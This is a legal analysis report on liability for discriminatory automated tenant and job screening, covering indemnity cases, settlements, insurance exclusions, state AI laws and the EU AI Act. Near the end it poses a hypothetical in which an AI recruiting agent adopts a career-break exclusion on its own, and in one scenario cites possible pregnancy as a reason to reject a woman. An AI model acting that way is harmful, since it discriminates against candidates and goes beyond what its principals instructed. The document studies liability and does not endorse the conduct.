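Vendors have a reasonable argument for these limits. A company that charges $25 for a report cannot cover a six-figure discrimination claim without raising its prices, and it doesn't control what the landlord does with the report. The argument is weaker when the vendor wrote the scoring formula. Under Inhabit's terms, customers are supposed to have qualified staff validate AI output, but a landlord that sees only a score of 570 has no way to check it.

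### What courts have said about passing on the loss

Northwest Airlines paid its male cabin attendants more than its female ones from 1947 to 1974, under agreements it had negotiated with their unions. After losing a class action worth more than $20 million, it sued the unions for contribution, meaning a share of what it owed. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled against the airline without dissent. The Court assumed that the unions bore significant responsibility, that the women could have recovered from them too, and that contribution would be good policy. But neither Title VII nor the Equal Pay Act provides for contribution, and the Court held that federal judges could not add a remedy to laws whose enforcement Congress had set out in such detail.

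The plaintiff's choice of defendant matters more because Title VII does not let a losing defendant make another company pay part of the judgment. If Arshon Harper wins his Title VII claim against Sirius XM, the company cannot use the statute to collect from its software vendor, iCIMS. If Derek Mobley wins his Title VII claim against Workday, Workday cannot use the statute to collect from the employers that turned its features on.

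The airline relied only on federal law, so the Court did not decide whether a contract could provide a right that the statute does not. Disability groups sued Archstone, an apartment developer, over 71 complexes that they said were inaccessible, and Archstone agreed to pay $1.4 million and fix the buildings. The architecture firm Niles Bolton had designed 15 of the complexes and had agreed by contract to indemnify Archstone for losses arising from its work. Repairs at those 15 complexes cost more than $2.5 million.

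In *Archstone Multifamily Series I v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), the Fourth Circuit held that the Fair Housing Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act overrode the promise to indemnify. An owner cannot delegate its duty to comply with those laws, and it would have less reason to comply if it could pass on the entire cost. Archstone also sued for breach of contract and negligence, but the court treated those as indemnity claims because Archstone was still seeking all its money back. Archstone asked for contribution, which would have covered only a share of the money, after three years of gathering evidence. The court held that this was too late and did not decide whether a contribution claim would otherwise have survived.

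Other courts have since allowed claims of that kind. In *City of Los Angeles v. AECOM Services* (2017), the Ninth Circuit let the city pursue contractors over a bus terminal that disabled passengers said they could not use. It distinguished the Fourth Circuit's case and found no clear sign that Congress meant to bar a public body's contract and contribution claims. In *George v. Overall Creek Apartments, LLC* (2024), a federal trial judge in Tennessee held that the Fair Housing Act does not bar a contract claim that in substance seeks contribution. The prevailing view is still against full indemnity, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *federal accessibility requirements are not delegable*, which warns owners that indemnity clauses probably offer little protection.

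A contract can therefore probably shift some of the loss where the statutes do not. A court might enforce a vendor's promise to pay its share of a discrimination loss, but a promise to cover the whole loss is more likely to fail. Chandler's right to claim settlement costs up to a cap looks more like a share, which should help make it enforceable. But the cases behind this distinction were about buildings, and a court might treat software differently.

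The Fourth Circuit's reasoning could also work against vendors. If a court found that a screening company's own formula violated the Fair Housing Act, a clause making the landlord repay the company would remove the company's reason to fix the formula. A judge who followed *Archstone* might refuse to enforce the clause. Many landlords would never seek that ruling, because paying the vendor's claim could cost less than contesting it.

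### The settlements compared

The table includes two Michigan settlements, because the state and its contractors paid separately.

| Settlement | Total | People covered | Average per person | Change to the product | Admission of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRent, 2024 | Up to $2.275 million | More than 400 | Less than $5,700 | No scores for the voucher holders it protects, for five years; formula unchanged | None |
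| iTutorGroup, 2023 | $365,000 | About 200 | About $1,825 | No requests for birth dates if it hires US tutors again | None |
| Michigan, state, 2022 | $20 million | About 3,200 | About $6,250 | The agency had already stopped automatic fraud findings in 2015 | None found by a court, but the attorney general called claimants "falsely accused" |
| Michigan, contractors, 2024 | $180,000 | 4 | $45,000 | The state had already hired a firm to replace the system | None |

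Each average is the total divided by the number of people, so Michigan's is $20,000,000 ÷ 3,200 = $6,250. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the SafeRent class had more than 400 tenants. Dividing $2,275,000 by 400 gives $5,688, and a larger class would lower that average.

Some of these totals include lawyers' fees. SafeRent's agreement set aside $1.175 million for tenants and up to $1.1 million for their lawyers, which leaves each tenant less than $2,940 on average. After being turned down, Mary Louis was paying $200 a month more for a worse apartment, so an average share would have covered less than 15 months of the extra rent.

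The averages also don't show how much individual losses differed. Only some of the applicants iTutorGroup rejected would otherwise have been hired. In Michigan, the money partly repaid what the state had seized, and the amounts seized varied widely. Patti Jo Cahoo's bill came to $35,475.

The number of people left out matters even more. Michigan's class excluded most of the roughly 40,000 people MiDAS accused. Spread across all 40,000, the $20 million comes to $500 each, although some had already received refunds and some may have committed fraud. The contractors' average of $45,000 per plaintiff is the highest in the table, but their total comes to $4.50 for each person accused.

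### Insurers are writing AI out of their policies

Insurance can shift the cost again, depending on the policy. Employment practices insurance generally covers discrimination claims by workers and applicants. Errors-and-omissions insurance covers mistakes in a company's professional services, so it matters most to vendors. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries, property damage and some wrongs such as defamation. Its standard American form has excluded claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act since 2013, so data companies had a gap in coverage well before insurers began to worry about AI.

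Many policies do not mention AI, and insurers call the resulting exposure "silent AI". *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that this was still true of most insurers' wording, which could leave claims in dispute. American insurers have started to add AI exclusions. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for errors-and-omissions and directors' policies that applies to almost any use of AI. Verisk, which drafts standard forms for much of the industry, followed with optional exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. These apply only to generative AI, which produces text, images and similar content, so they probably would not exclude claims over a tenant score.

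In July 2026, insurers were preparing to exclude AI risk, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). By November, exclusions were spreading through both general liability and errors-and-omissions policies, and most policyholders had not checked their cover, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Some British insurers are instead adding wording that expressly covers AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

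Some in the American industry dislike the change. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reported that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage and mentions screening job applicants among the ways businesses now use AI.

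In screening cases, insurers and policyholders would have room to dispute whether the software counts as AI. The judge in the MiDAS litigation thought the system hardly qualified, lawyers disagree about iTutorGroup's age limit, and Cigna denies that its claims-sorting tool is AI. A company whose policy excludes AI-related claims would want to call its software a simple set of rules, even if it had advertised it as artificial intelligence.

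### Do these sums give companies a reason to prevent errors?

A payout deters a company only if the company expects to pay it. iTutorGroup could have removed its age limit at almost no cost, so expecting to pay $365,000 would probably have been reason enough to remove it. But the rule came to light because one applicant applied twice with different birth dates. If only one such rule in ten were discovered, the expected cost of keeping it would be $36,500.

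Wrong records are a harder case because each manual check to prevent them costs money. The $15 million that TransUnion paid federal agencies and tenants in 2023 would buy about 2.1 million manual checks of court data at $7 each. A vendor that needed more checks than that over the same period would have saved money by paying the settlement instead. It would still have had good reason to adopt cheaper precautions, such as comparing full names and birth dates, which would prevent many of the same errors.

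Settlements like those reached so far would be small expenses for the largest vendors. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. If each received $1,825, the average payout in the iTutorGroup settlement, the total would be about $27 million, or roughly 0.3% of the $8.4 billion in revenue Workday reported for the year to January 2025. An actual settlement could be much larger, since a nationwide class could have many times more members, who could also seek lost wages.

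Some of the other costs probably deter defendants more than the payments to claimants do. SafeRent gave the expense of litigation as a reason for settling, and the settlement took away part of its market for five years. CoreLogic spent almost eight years defending a suit by one family and one nonprofit before it won. Michigan expected to pay $78 million to replace MiDAS, nearly four times what it paid the claimants, although it may have had other reasons to want a new system.

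Terms like Inhabit's weaken the vendor's incentive to fix a secret formula, because the landlord may have to pay for the consequences even though only the vendor can change the weights. The landlord could choose another vendor, but without independent public validation of the models, it has little besides price on which to compare them.

A large vendor that has to pay claims itself because of the new insurance exclusions has more reason to test its product. But a small vendor with few assets may go bankrupt after a large judgment, leaving the applicant with nothing to collect unless she also sued the landlord.

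## How have legislatures and regulators changed who is liable for screening decisions?

Colorado has banned one of the contract terms that vendors use to pass on their losses. From January 1, 2027, neither a vendor nor its customer there can make the other pay for its own part in a discriminatory decision. The ban is one of several new state rules on automated screening, adopted while federal agencies were abandoning disparate impact, the theory behind most of the discrimination suits described so far.

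### Four states, four divisions of duty

In all four states, someone who suffers discrimination still sues under general civil rights law. The states differ on whether that person can hold the vendor liable and on what the vendor must do before anyone complains.

| State | In force | Who can sue | What the vendor must tell the deployer | Does bias testing help the defense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
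| California (jobs) | October 1, 2025 | The applicant or employee, and the state | Nothing | Yes, and a lack of testing can hurt |
| Illinois (jobs) | January 1, 2026 | The person harmed, through a state agency or in court | Nothing | The law does not mention it |
| Connecticut (jobs) | October 1, 2026; notices for tools deployed from October 1, 2027 | The person harmed, for discrimination; only the attorney general, for missing notices | Whatever the employer needs for its notices | A court may consider it |
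| Colorado (jobs, housing, credit, insurance and more) | January 1, 2027 | The person harmed, for discrimination; only the attorney general, for missing notices | Intended uses, known risks and limits, types of training data, instructions, updates | The law does not mention it |

California's rules come closest to Judge Lin's reasoning in the Workday case. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines an agent as anyone who acts for an employer, directly or indirectly, "to exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer", such as screening applicants with software. An agent also counts as an employer, so an applicant can sue the vendor directly. The employer is also liable for discrimination its agents commit within the scope of the relationship.

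An earlier draft, the California Civil Rights Council's *Automated Decision System Regulations Proposed Text* (2024), would have defined "agent" to include any third party that administered an automated system for an employer's use in hiring. Under that definition, Workday would have had little room to dispute that it was an agent. The adopted wording lets a vendor argue that it supplied a tool and the employer did the screening. Workday makes the same argument under the older statutes.

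The California rules do not require anyone to test for bias, but they make "evidence, or the lack of evidence" of testing relevant to a claim or a defense. Courts can consider how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and what the company did about it. This puts pressure on vendors that keep their tests confidential, as Workday has. A company usually cannot withhold its tests as privileged and also cite them as proof of care, and in California its opponent can now point to the lack of testing evidence. Testing also carries a risk, because ignoring a disparity that the tests found would hurt a company's case more than the results alone.

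California employers must now keep an automated system's input and output data for four years instead of two. A vendor that counts as an agent presumably has the same duty, which could preserve the scores and outcomes that Mobley's lawyers have struggled to get. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) describes the rules as clarifying existing law, so plaintiffs may try to use them in disputes about earlier conduct.

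The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804* puts the whole duty on the employer. An employer breaks the law if it uses AI that "has the effect of" discriminating, so a plaintiff does not have to prove intent. Employers also cannot use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, which Arshon Harper says the software at Sirius XM did. The Illinois definition of "employer" lacks the words "any agent", which Lin relied on in the case against Workday. The same statute names an employer's agents when it bans sexual harassment, so a court would find it hard to interpret the AI provision to cover vendors.

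Illinois employers must also give notice that they use AI. The provision covers recruitment and hiring but requires notice only to "an employee", which the Act defines as someone who works for pay, so it is unclear whether employers must tell applicants. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence in Employment (Public Act 103-0804)* (2026) announced proposed rules in May on when and how to give notice, and invited comments until June 29. People can enforce the Act by filing an agency charge or suing in state court, according to SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*.

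The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), known as SB 5 before it passed, has two parts that take effect a year apart. Since October 2026, an employer accused of discrimination cannot cite its use of an automated tool as a defense. The state's human rights commission or a court may consider bias testing. The wording of this provision nearly matches California's rules but omits their phrase about a lack of evidence.

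The other part requires an employer that deploys a tool in October 2027 or later to tell applicants in writing, before it makes a decision, which tool it uses, what personal data the tool will analyze and where the data came from. The vendor must give the employer the information it needs for the notice, or agree by contract to give the notice itself. "Deploy" means to put a tool into use, so an employer that started using one in September 2027 could argue that the notice rules never apply to it.

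A Connecticut applicant who wants to sue the vendor could use an older clause that forbids anyone, "whether an employer or an employee or not", to aid or abet job discrimination. Mobley's similar claim under California law failed, which suggests that this route is probably harder than the legal-agent theory. The new provisions cover only employment, so they would not have helped Carmen Arroyo, whose dispute arose in Connecticut.

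### Colorado's split of fault

Colorado passed the first broad American AI law in 2024, and the governor signed it despite "reservations" (privacy group EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). The law never took effect. On May 14, 2026, he signed a replacement that dropped the original duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). A court challenge by the AI company xAI could still delay the new law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

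The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a deployer to tell people that it uses an automated tool and, within 30 days of refusing them, to explain the part the tool played. They can then ask the deployer to correct wrong data and, where "commercially reasonable", to have a person reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must look at the primary evidence and must not default to the tool's output. The property manager who could not open Mikhail Arroyo's record would not meet that standard. Marisol Garcia, the fictional tenant, could have someone else's eviction removed from her file, but she could not have her score of 570 corrected, because the right to correction excludes scores and predictions.

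Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The rules on damages could matter more. In a discrimination suit under state law, the court must divide fault between vendor and deployer according to how much each contributed. The vendor is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the vendor intended or marketed it, and if the output had more than a trivial effect on the decision. If Garcia won $50,000 and the court put 70% of the fault on the vendor that wrote the formula, the vendor's share would be $35,000 and the landlord's $15,000. The law would also void a contract clause that made the landlord pay the vendor's share, although either company could still insure itself.

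The Second Circuit cleared CoreLogic entirely because of WinnResidential's choices, whereas a Colorado court could treat such choices as a reason to give the vendor a small share of the liability. But the statute says only that a vendor "may be held liable" under existing discrimination laws, so a vendor can still argue that those laws do not cover it or that it did not cause the refusal. Dividing the award can also hurt the plaintiff. The new law does not itself let Garcia collect the full sum from either company, so if the vendor went bankrupt, she might lose the $35,000 it owed her unless other Colorado law let her collect it from the other company.

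None of the four laws is aimed at the data source. Connecticut and Colorado require deployers to disclose where personal data came from, though Colorado requires this only on request. With that disclosure, Kevin Moore, the invented warehouse applicant, would at least have known where to look for the source of the wrong record.

### What the federal agencies gave up

The April 2025 executive order has had different effects in employment, housing and credit because disparate impact has a different legal basis in each.

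The disparate-impact test is most secure in employment law, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 and neither a president nor an agency can remove it. But the EEOC told its staff to close, by the end of September 2025, all pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. Workers must still file a charge with the agency before suing, and it then issues a notice that lets them go to court. They lose its investigation, including its power to demand an employer's records. That loss matters in screening cases because applicants rarely have the data, although the EEOC had brought few such cases itself.

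Tenants could still bring disparate-impact claims if HUD deletes its regulation, as it has proposed, because the Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act itself allows them. The vote was five to four, so a different majority could reconsider the ruling.

Credit applicants have less protection. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, permits disparate-impact claims. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact. In November the CFPB proposed rewriting its credit regulation to state that the Act does not allow such claims. Judges do not have to accept that reading under *Loper Bright*, the decision Workday cited against the EEOC's old position.

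Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars race discrimination by recipients of federal money, including many state benefits agencies. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that only the government, not private plaintiffs, can enforce the disparate-impact regulations under that law. The Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact regulations in December 2025.

### What the EU requires, and what it leaves out

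The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes far more duties in advance than any American state does. It calls the vendor a "provider" and treats software for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk. Tenant screening by private landlords is not on the list, so a tenant score would probably be covered only if it counted as a credit score.

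Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage its risks, examine its training data for bias, document how it works, build in logging and human oversight, and give deployers instructions. The deployer must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people that it is using the system on them. Public bodies, lenders and some insurers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. A person significantly harmed by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. A deployer that substantially modifies a system takes on the provider's duties, although choosing ordinary settings like CrimSAFE's would probably not count as a substantial modification.

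These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU bodies reached a political agreement in May to delay the Act, as Goodwin notes. The new date for uses such as hiring and credit is December 2, 2027.

The EU AI Act provides for fines but gives a rejected applicant no right to damages. The European Commission proposed a separate directive under which courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, could presume that a breach caused the harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A new directive on defective products covers software sold after December 9, 2026, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a lost job or apartment.

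Applicants therefore depend on national discrimination law and on the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, which gives a right to compensation for violations. The GDPR can apply directly to a vendor. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR generally restricts such decisions. CoreLogic's defense that the customer made the decision would be much weaker in the EU for a vendor whose customers usually follow its scores.

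### Do advance duties work better than lawsuits?

The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard comparison of lawsuits and regulation in 1984. Lawsuits work well when a company understands the risk it creates better than a regulator could. They work badly when victims cannot tell who harmed them, or when the company could not pay for the harm. A screening vendor knows its formula better than any agency does, which favors lawsuits, but the people it scores seldom know that they were scored, which favors regulation.

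New York City has the longest experience with regulating screening tools in advance. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an employer that relies heavily on an automated hiring tool to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity but not by age, so it would not have tested the main claim against Workday.

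A New York State Comptroller's audit in December 2025 called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. Applicants also often did not know that AI was screening them, according to the comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but weak enforcement gives employers little reason to fear them.

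Few employers have published audits or notices. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers for the required postings and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find as of early November 2024, 116 in all, and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies. These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer can decide privately that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and an outsider cannot tell that employer from one that is ignoring the law.

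The law led some employers to stop using the tools even though the city was not enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the software, since a hurried recruiter can be biased too.

Lawsuits have also had mixed results. The SafeRent suit stopped the company from scoring a group of voucher holders, a more definite change than anything the city's auditors found. But Mobley sued in February 2023 and still lacks the data to show whether Workday's tools disadvantage older people. Duties imposed in advance could have produced that data before he applied.

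New York's experience is mainly evidence against rules that let companies decide whether they are covered and then rely on complaints from people who don't know a tool was used. Colorado has partly fixed the first problem, because its law applies whenever a tool's output has a more than trivial effect on the outcome. The second problem remains, because people cannot sue over a missing notice and the state has budgeted for less than half of a full-time position to look for missing notices.

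Laws that give potential plaintiffs evidence seem more promising than either approach alone. California's requirement to keep records for four years and its rule on testing do this, but the rules do not require anyone to tell applicants that a tool screened them. Illinois requires notice and allows private suits, but its law does not cover the vendor. Businesses object that such duties cost money even when a tool is harmless. That objection is fair for annual audits but weaker for keeping records that the software already produces.

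Duties that apply before anyone is harmed have also been easier to undo than the right to sue afterward. Colorado repealed its main ones before they took effect, and the EU has postponed its by sixteen months. The disparate-impact claim in Title VII has survived an executive order against it because only Congress or the courts can remove it.

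## Would these rulings apply to an AI agent that acts without a human decision?

The lawsuits and state laws described so far mostly concern software that scores or flags people, leaving an organization to accept or refuse them. An AI agent can also make that decision itself.

Suppose Brightwater, an invented freight company, rents an AI agent from a vendor to recruit dispatchers. The agent searches networking sites, contacts 1,000 candidates and interviews them by chat. It sends 100 of them to Brightwater's managers and rejects the other 900, whose files nobody at Brightwater reads. Half of the candidates are women, but only 30 of the 100 sent to the managers are, so 6% of the women pass and 14% of the men. Many of the 900 are rejected for ordinary reasons, such as having no experience. The difference in pass rates between women and men comes from one rule, which excludes anyone who has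 spent more than six months out of work in the past five years. Many of the people it excludes left work to look after children.

Brightwater could have written the rule into its instructions, or the vendor could have built it into the product for every customer. It is also possible that neither company mentioned career breaks. Brightwater may have asked only for "reliable" people, and the AI agent may have begun to treat career breaks as a sign of unreliability partway through the task.

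The table shows the likely results if judges extended the reasoning in the Workday and CoreLogic cases to this example. The CoreLogic case was about housing, so a judge hearing an employment claim could view causation differently.

| | Brightwater wrote the rule | The vendor built it in | The AI agent adopted it during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Brightwater answer for the unequal effect? | Yes, unless it can justify the rule | Yes, unless it can justify the rule | Yes, and a rule nobody chose is hard to justify |
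| Is the vendor Brightwater's legal agent? | Doubtful, if the software only applied the rule | Probably | Probably |
| Is the vendor close enough to the harm? | Probably not | Probably | Unsettled |

### Why Brightwater cannot blame the software

Brightwater used the AI agent, so no matter who wrote the rule, under Title VII it would have to justify excluding people with career breaks as job-related and necessary to the business. Hiring ten women and ten men from the shortlist would not remove that obligation because, as Chang notes, the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory step along the way.

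If the AI agent adopted the rule itself, the rejected women would have trouble finding out about it. Title VII plaintiffs normally have to identify the particular practice that harmed them, but if the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the statute lets them challenge the whole process as one practice. This exception might cover an AI agent that weighs everything a candidate writes in a chat, and Brightwater would then have to justify the whole process without being able to explain it.

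The law on intentional discrimination is harder to apply to software. Suppose the AI agent's log showed that it had rejected a woman because she might become pregnant. If a human recruiter had written that entry, the woman would have strong evidence of intent and could seek compensatory and punitive damages, which Title VII does not allow for disparate impact. Brightwater could reply that software has no intentions and that no employee knew about the entry.

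Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts should not accept this kind of reply. They want the law to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and to hold the people and companies behind it to objective standards such as reasonable care. In their view, nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

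They apply the idea to defamation and copyright, but it would be awkward in discrimination law. An unequal effect is often foreseeable, so presuming that the AI agent intended it would turn many disparate-impact claims into claims of intentional discrimination. Judge Lin treated the two kinds of claim separately in the Workday case. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a more selective method that uses a set of factors to decide when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific purpose. A rejection logged with pregnancy as the reason would presumably be one of the easier cases for finding intent.

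### Software as an instrument

Brightwater might argue instead that the AI agent exceeded its instructions, as an employee sometimes does. That argument treats the software as a legal agent. But the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the summary of the law that Chang relies on, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which cannot be principals or agents.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes this as the apparent consensus but points out that it has little support. The Restatement qualifies its statement with "at present" and cites only one article for it. Other scholars would apply agency law to software, partly because human agents have always had discretion and have sometimes used it against their principals' wishes.

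The Restatement's position follows from the usual definition of agency, in which a legal agent consents to act for someone else, owes that person loyalty and can be sued for its own wrongs. A program cannot consent, and it has no money to pay a judgment. In the Workday case, the alleged legal agent is therefore the company, which uses its software to do the work.

The distinction affects Brightwater because a human agent's authority has limits. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) gives the example of an assistant whose boss wants a document to reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. The boss never approved the price, but the assistant probably had implied authority to pay it, because a reasonable person could have understood the instructions that way. If the assistant had chartered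 a plane, the boss could have denied giving that authority. If the AI agent were a legal agent, Brightwater could argue that no reasonable recruiter would read "reliable" as a ban on career breaks.

The argument that an agent exceeded its authority would be weak in a discrimination case even if the agent were a human recruiter, because employers are generally liable for what their recruiters do on the job. It is weaker still for an AI agent, because a tool has no authority to exceed. Brightwater is therefore liable for the AI agent's rejections as if it had rejected the candidates itself.

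Treating software as a legal agent could also reward carelessness. Kolt quotes another scholar, Matthew Oliver, who observes that a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has over the agent. If the same rule applied to AI programs, their operators could avoid liability by failing to control them.

### Air Canada's chatbot and contracts made by software

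Air Canada made an argument like Brightwater's about its website chatbot and lost. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was looking for a flight to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to another page of the site that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare both ways, and the airline then refused the discount.

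In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers decided the dispute for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia. He took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

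Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, although the case is sometimes summarized as requiring a company to honor its chatbot's promise. The airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care but did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt lost C$650.88 by reasonably relying on it. The decision is a weak precedent because it does not bind courts, and because Air Canada neither explained its argument nor told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used.

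*Moffatt* would help a candidate whom Brightwater's AI agent misinformed, for example by telling her that a document due on Wednesday was due on Friday. She would have to persuade a court that an employer owes candidates the duty that an airline owes its customers. The decision supports treating the AI agent's acts as Brightwater's own, but it does not help the 900 with their complaint about the rule.

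American contract law took a similar position long before today's AI agents. Nearly every state has adopted a 1999 model law that lets "electronic agents", its term for software that acts without human review, make contracts for the people who use them. Ayres and Balkin quote Connecticut's version, under which a contract can be valid "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the software did. A federal law from 2000 adds that the software's action must be legally attributable to the person it would bind. If Brightwater let its AI agent make job offers and a dispatcher accepted one, the company could not escape the contract just because no manager had seen the offer. These laws cover only how contracts are made, so the rejected candidates could not sue under them.

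### What the employer hands to the vendor

Lin's delegated-function test for vendors is based on what job the employer handed over, not how the vendor does it, so an AI agent fits the test at least as easily as a scoring tool. Workday can argue that its customers' recruiters choose whom to reject, but Brightwater's vendor cannot, because its product found, interviewed and rejected the candidates. Chang's stricter test, which depends on how heavily recruiters rely on the software, leads to the same result because no recruiter looked at the 900. Calling the vendor an independent contractor in the contract would not change this, since Chang notes that under the Restatement the facts of the relationship matter more than its label.

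The vendor has its best defense if Brightwater wrote the rule. Lin's test does not cover software that only applies an employer's criteria, so the vendor would argue that a spreadsheet could have applied Brightwater's six-month limit. The women would reply that spreadsheets do not find candidates or question them. They could add that a human recruiting firm would struggle to defend itself by saying that its client ordered the discrimination. Judge Lawson rejected a similar defense from FAST, which had built Michigan's fraud-detection system to the state's instructions, but he was applying constitutional law.

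The vendor can say that it never chose the criterion if the AI agent adopted the rule, but not if the vendor built it in. Either way, the delegated-function test does not require that anyone chose the criterion. The vendor might also argue that Brightwater could not control a rule it did not know about. On Chang's reading, Brightwater's unused right to stop or reconfigure the AI agent is enough control.

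The employment-agency theory, which failed against Workday because Derek Mobley had found every job opening himself, could also work in this example. Brightwater's AI agent finds the candidates, which is what Lin thought an employment agency does. If the vendor counts as an employment agency, Title VII regulates it directly, and the women would not have to prove that the vendor was Brightwater's legal agent.

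Both theories depend on the wording of discrimination statutes, which varies. Illinois' rule on AI in hiring, for example, lacks the words Lin relied on. Under the Fair Housing Act, a tenant rejected by an AI leasing agent could sue the agent's vendor without a delegation theory, but would still have to prove proximate cause. In a negligence case, a judge would have no such wording to apply and would have to decide whether the vendor owed candidates a duty of care.

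### A court that treated an AI agent as a tool

The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind Lin, has since described an AI agent as its user's tool. The AI company Perplexity offers a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

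In March 2026 a trial judge issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The judge reasoned that Perplexity's assistant needed Amazon's authorization even when customers had given it access to their accounts, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on August 4. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the decision depended on one word in the law, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person and held that the assistant, "however advanced", was a tool. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next, but only the browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's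 computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

Brightwater's vendor would cite this decision to argue that the user of an AI agent is the one who acts, so Brightwater rejected the 900 candidates and the vendor only supplied a tool. But the judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They were interpreting a law with criminal penalties, which courts read narrowly, and they worried that a broader reading could make ordinary users criminals. The result also depended on the user's browser making the contact. A recruiting AI agent would more likely run on the vendor's servers and send its messages from there.

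The hacking case was about who accessed a computer, while Lin's test is about who performed the employer's function. Perplexity's servers worked out the assistant's steps, but that did not make Perplexity the one accessing Amazon. Under Lin's test, the same fact would count heavily against a recruiting vendor. A company can be a legal agent even if the software it runs is a tool, just as an accountant who uses a calculator still works for the client.

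### When nobody decides after the software

CoreLogic avoided liability because of choices the landlord, WinnResidential, made. Some came before the search, such as which criminal records counted, and others came after it, such as whether to approve the application. With Brightwater's AI agent, the only human choices are the instructions given beforehand.

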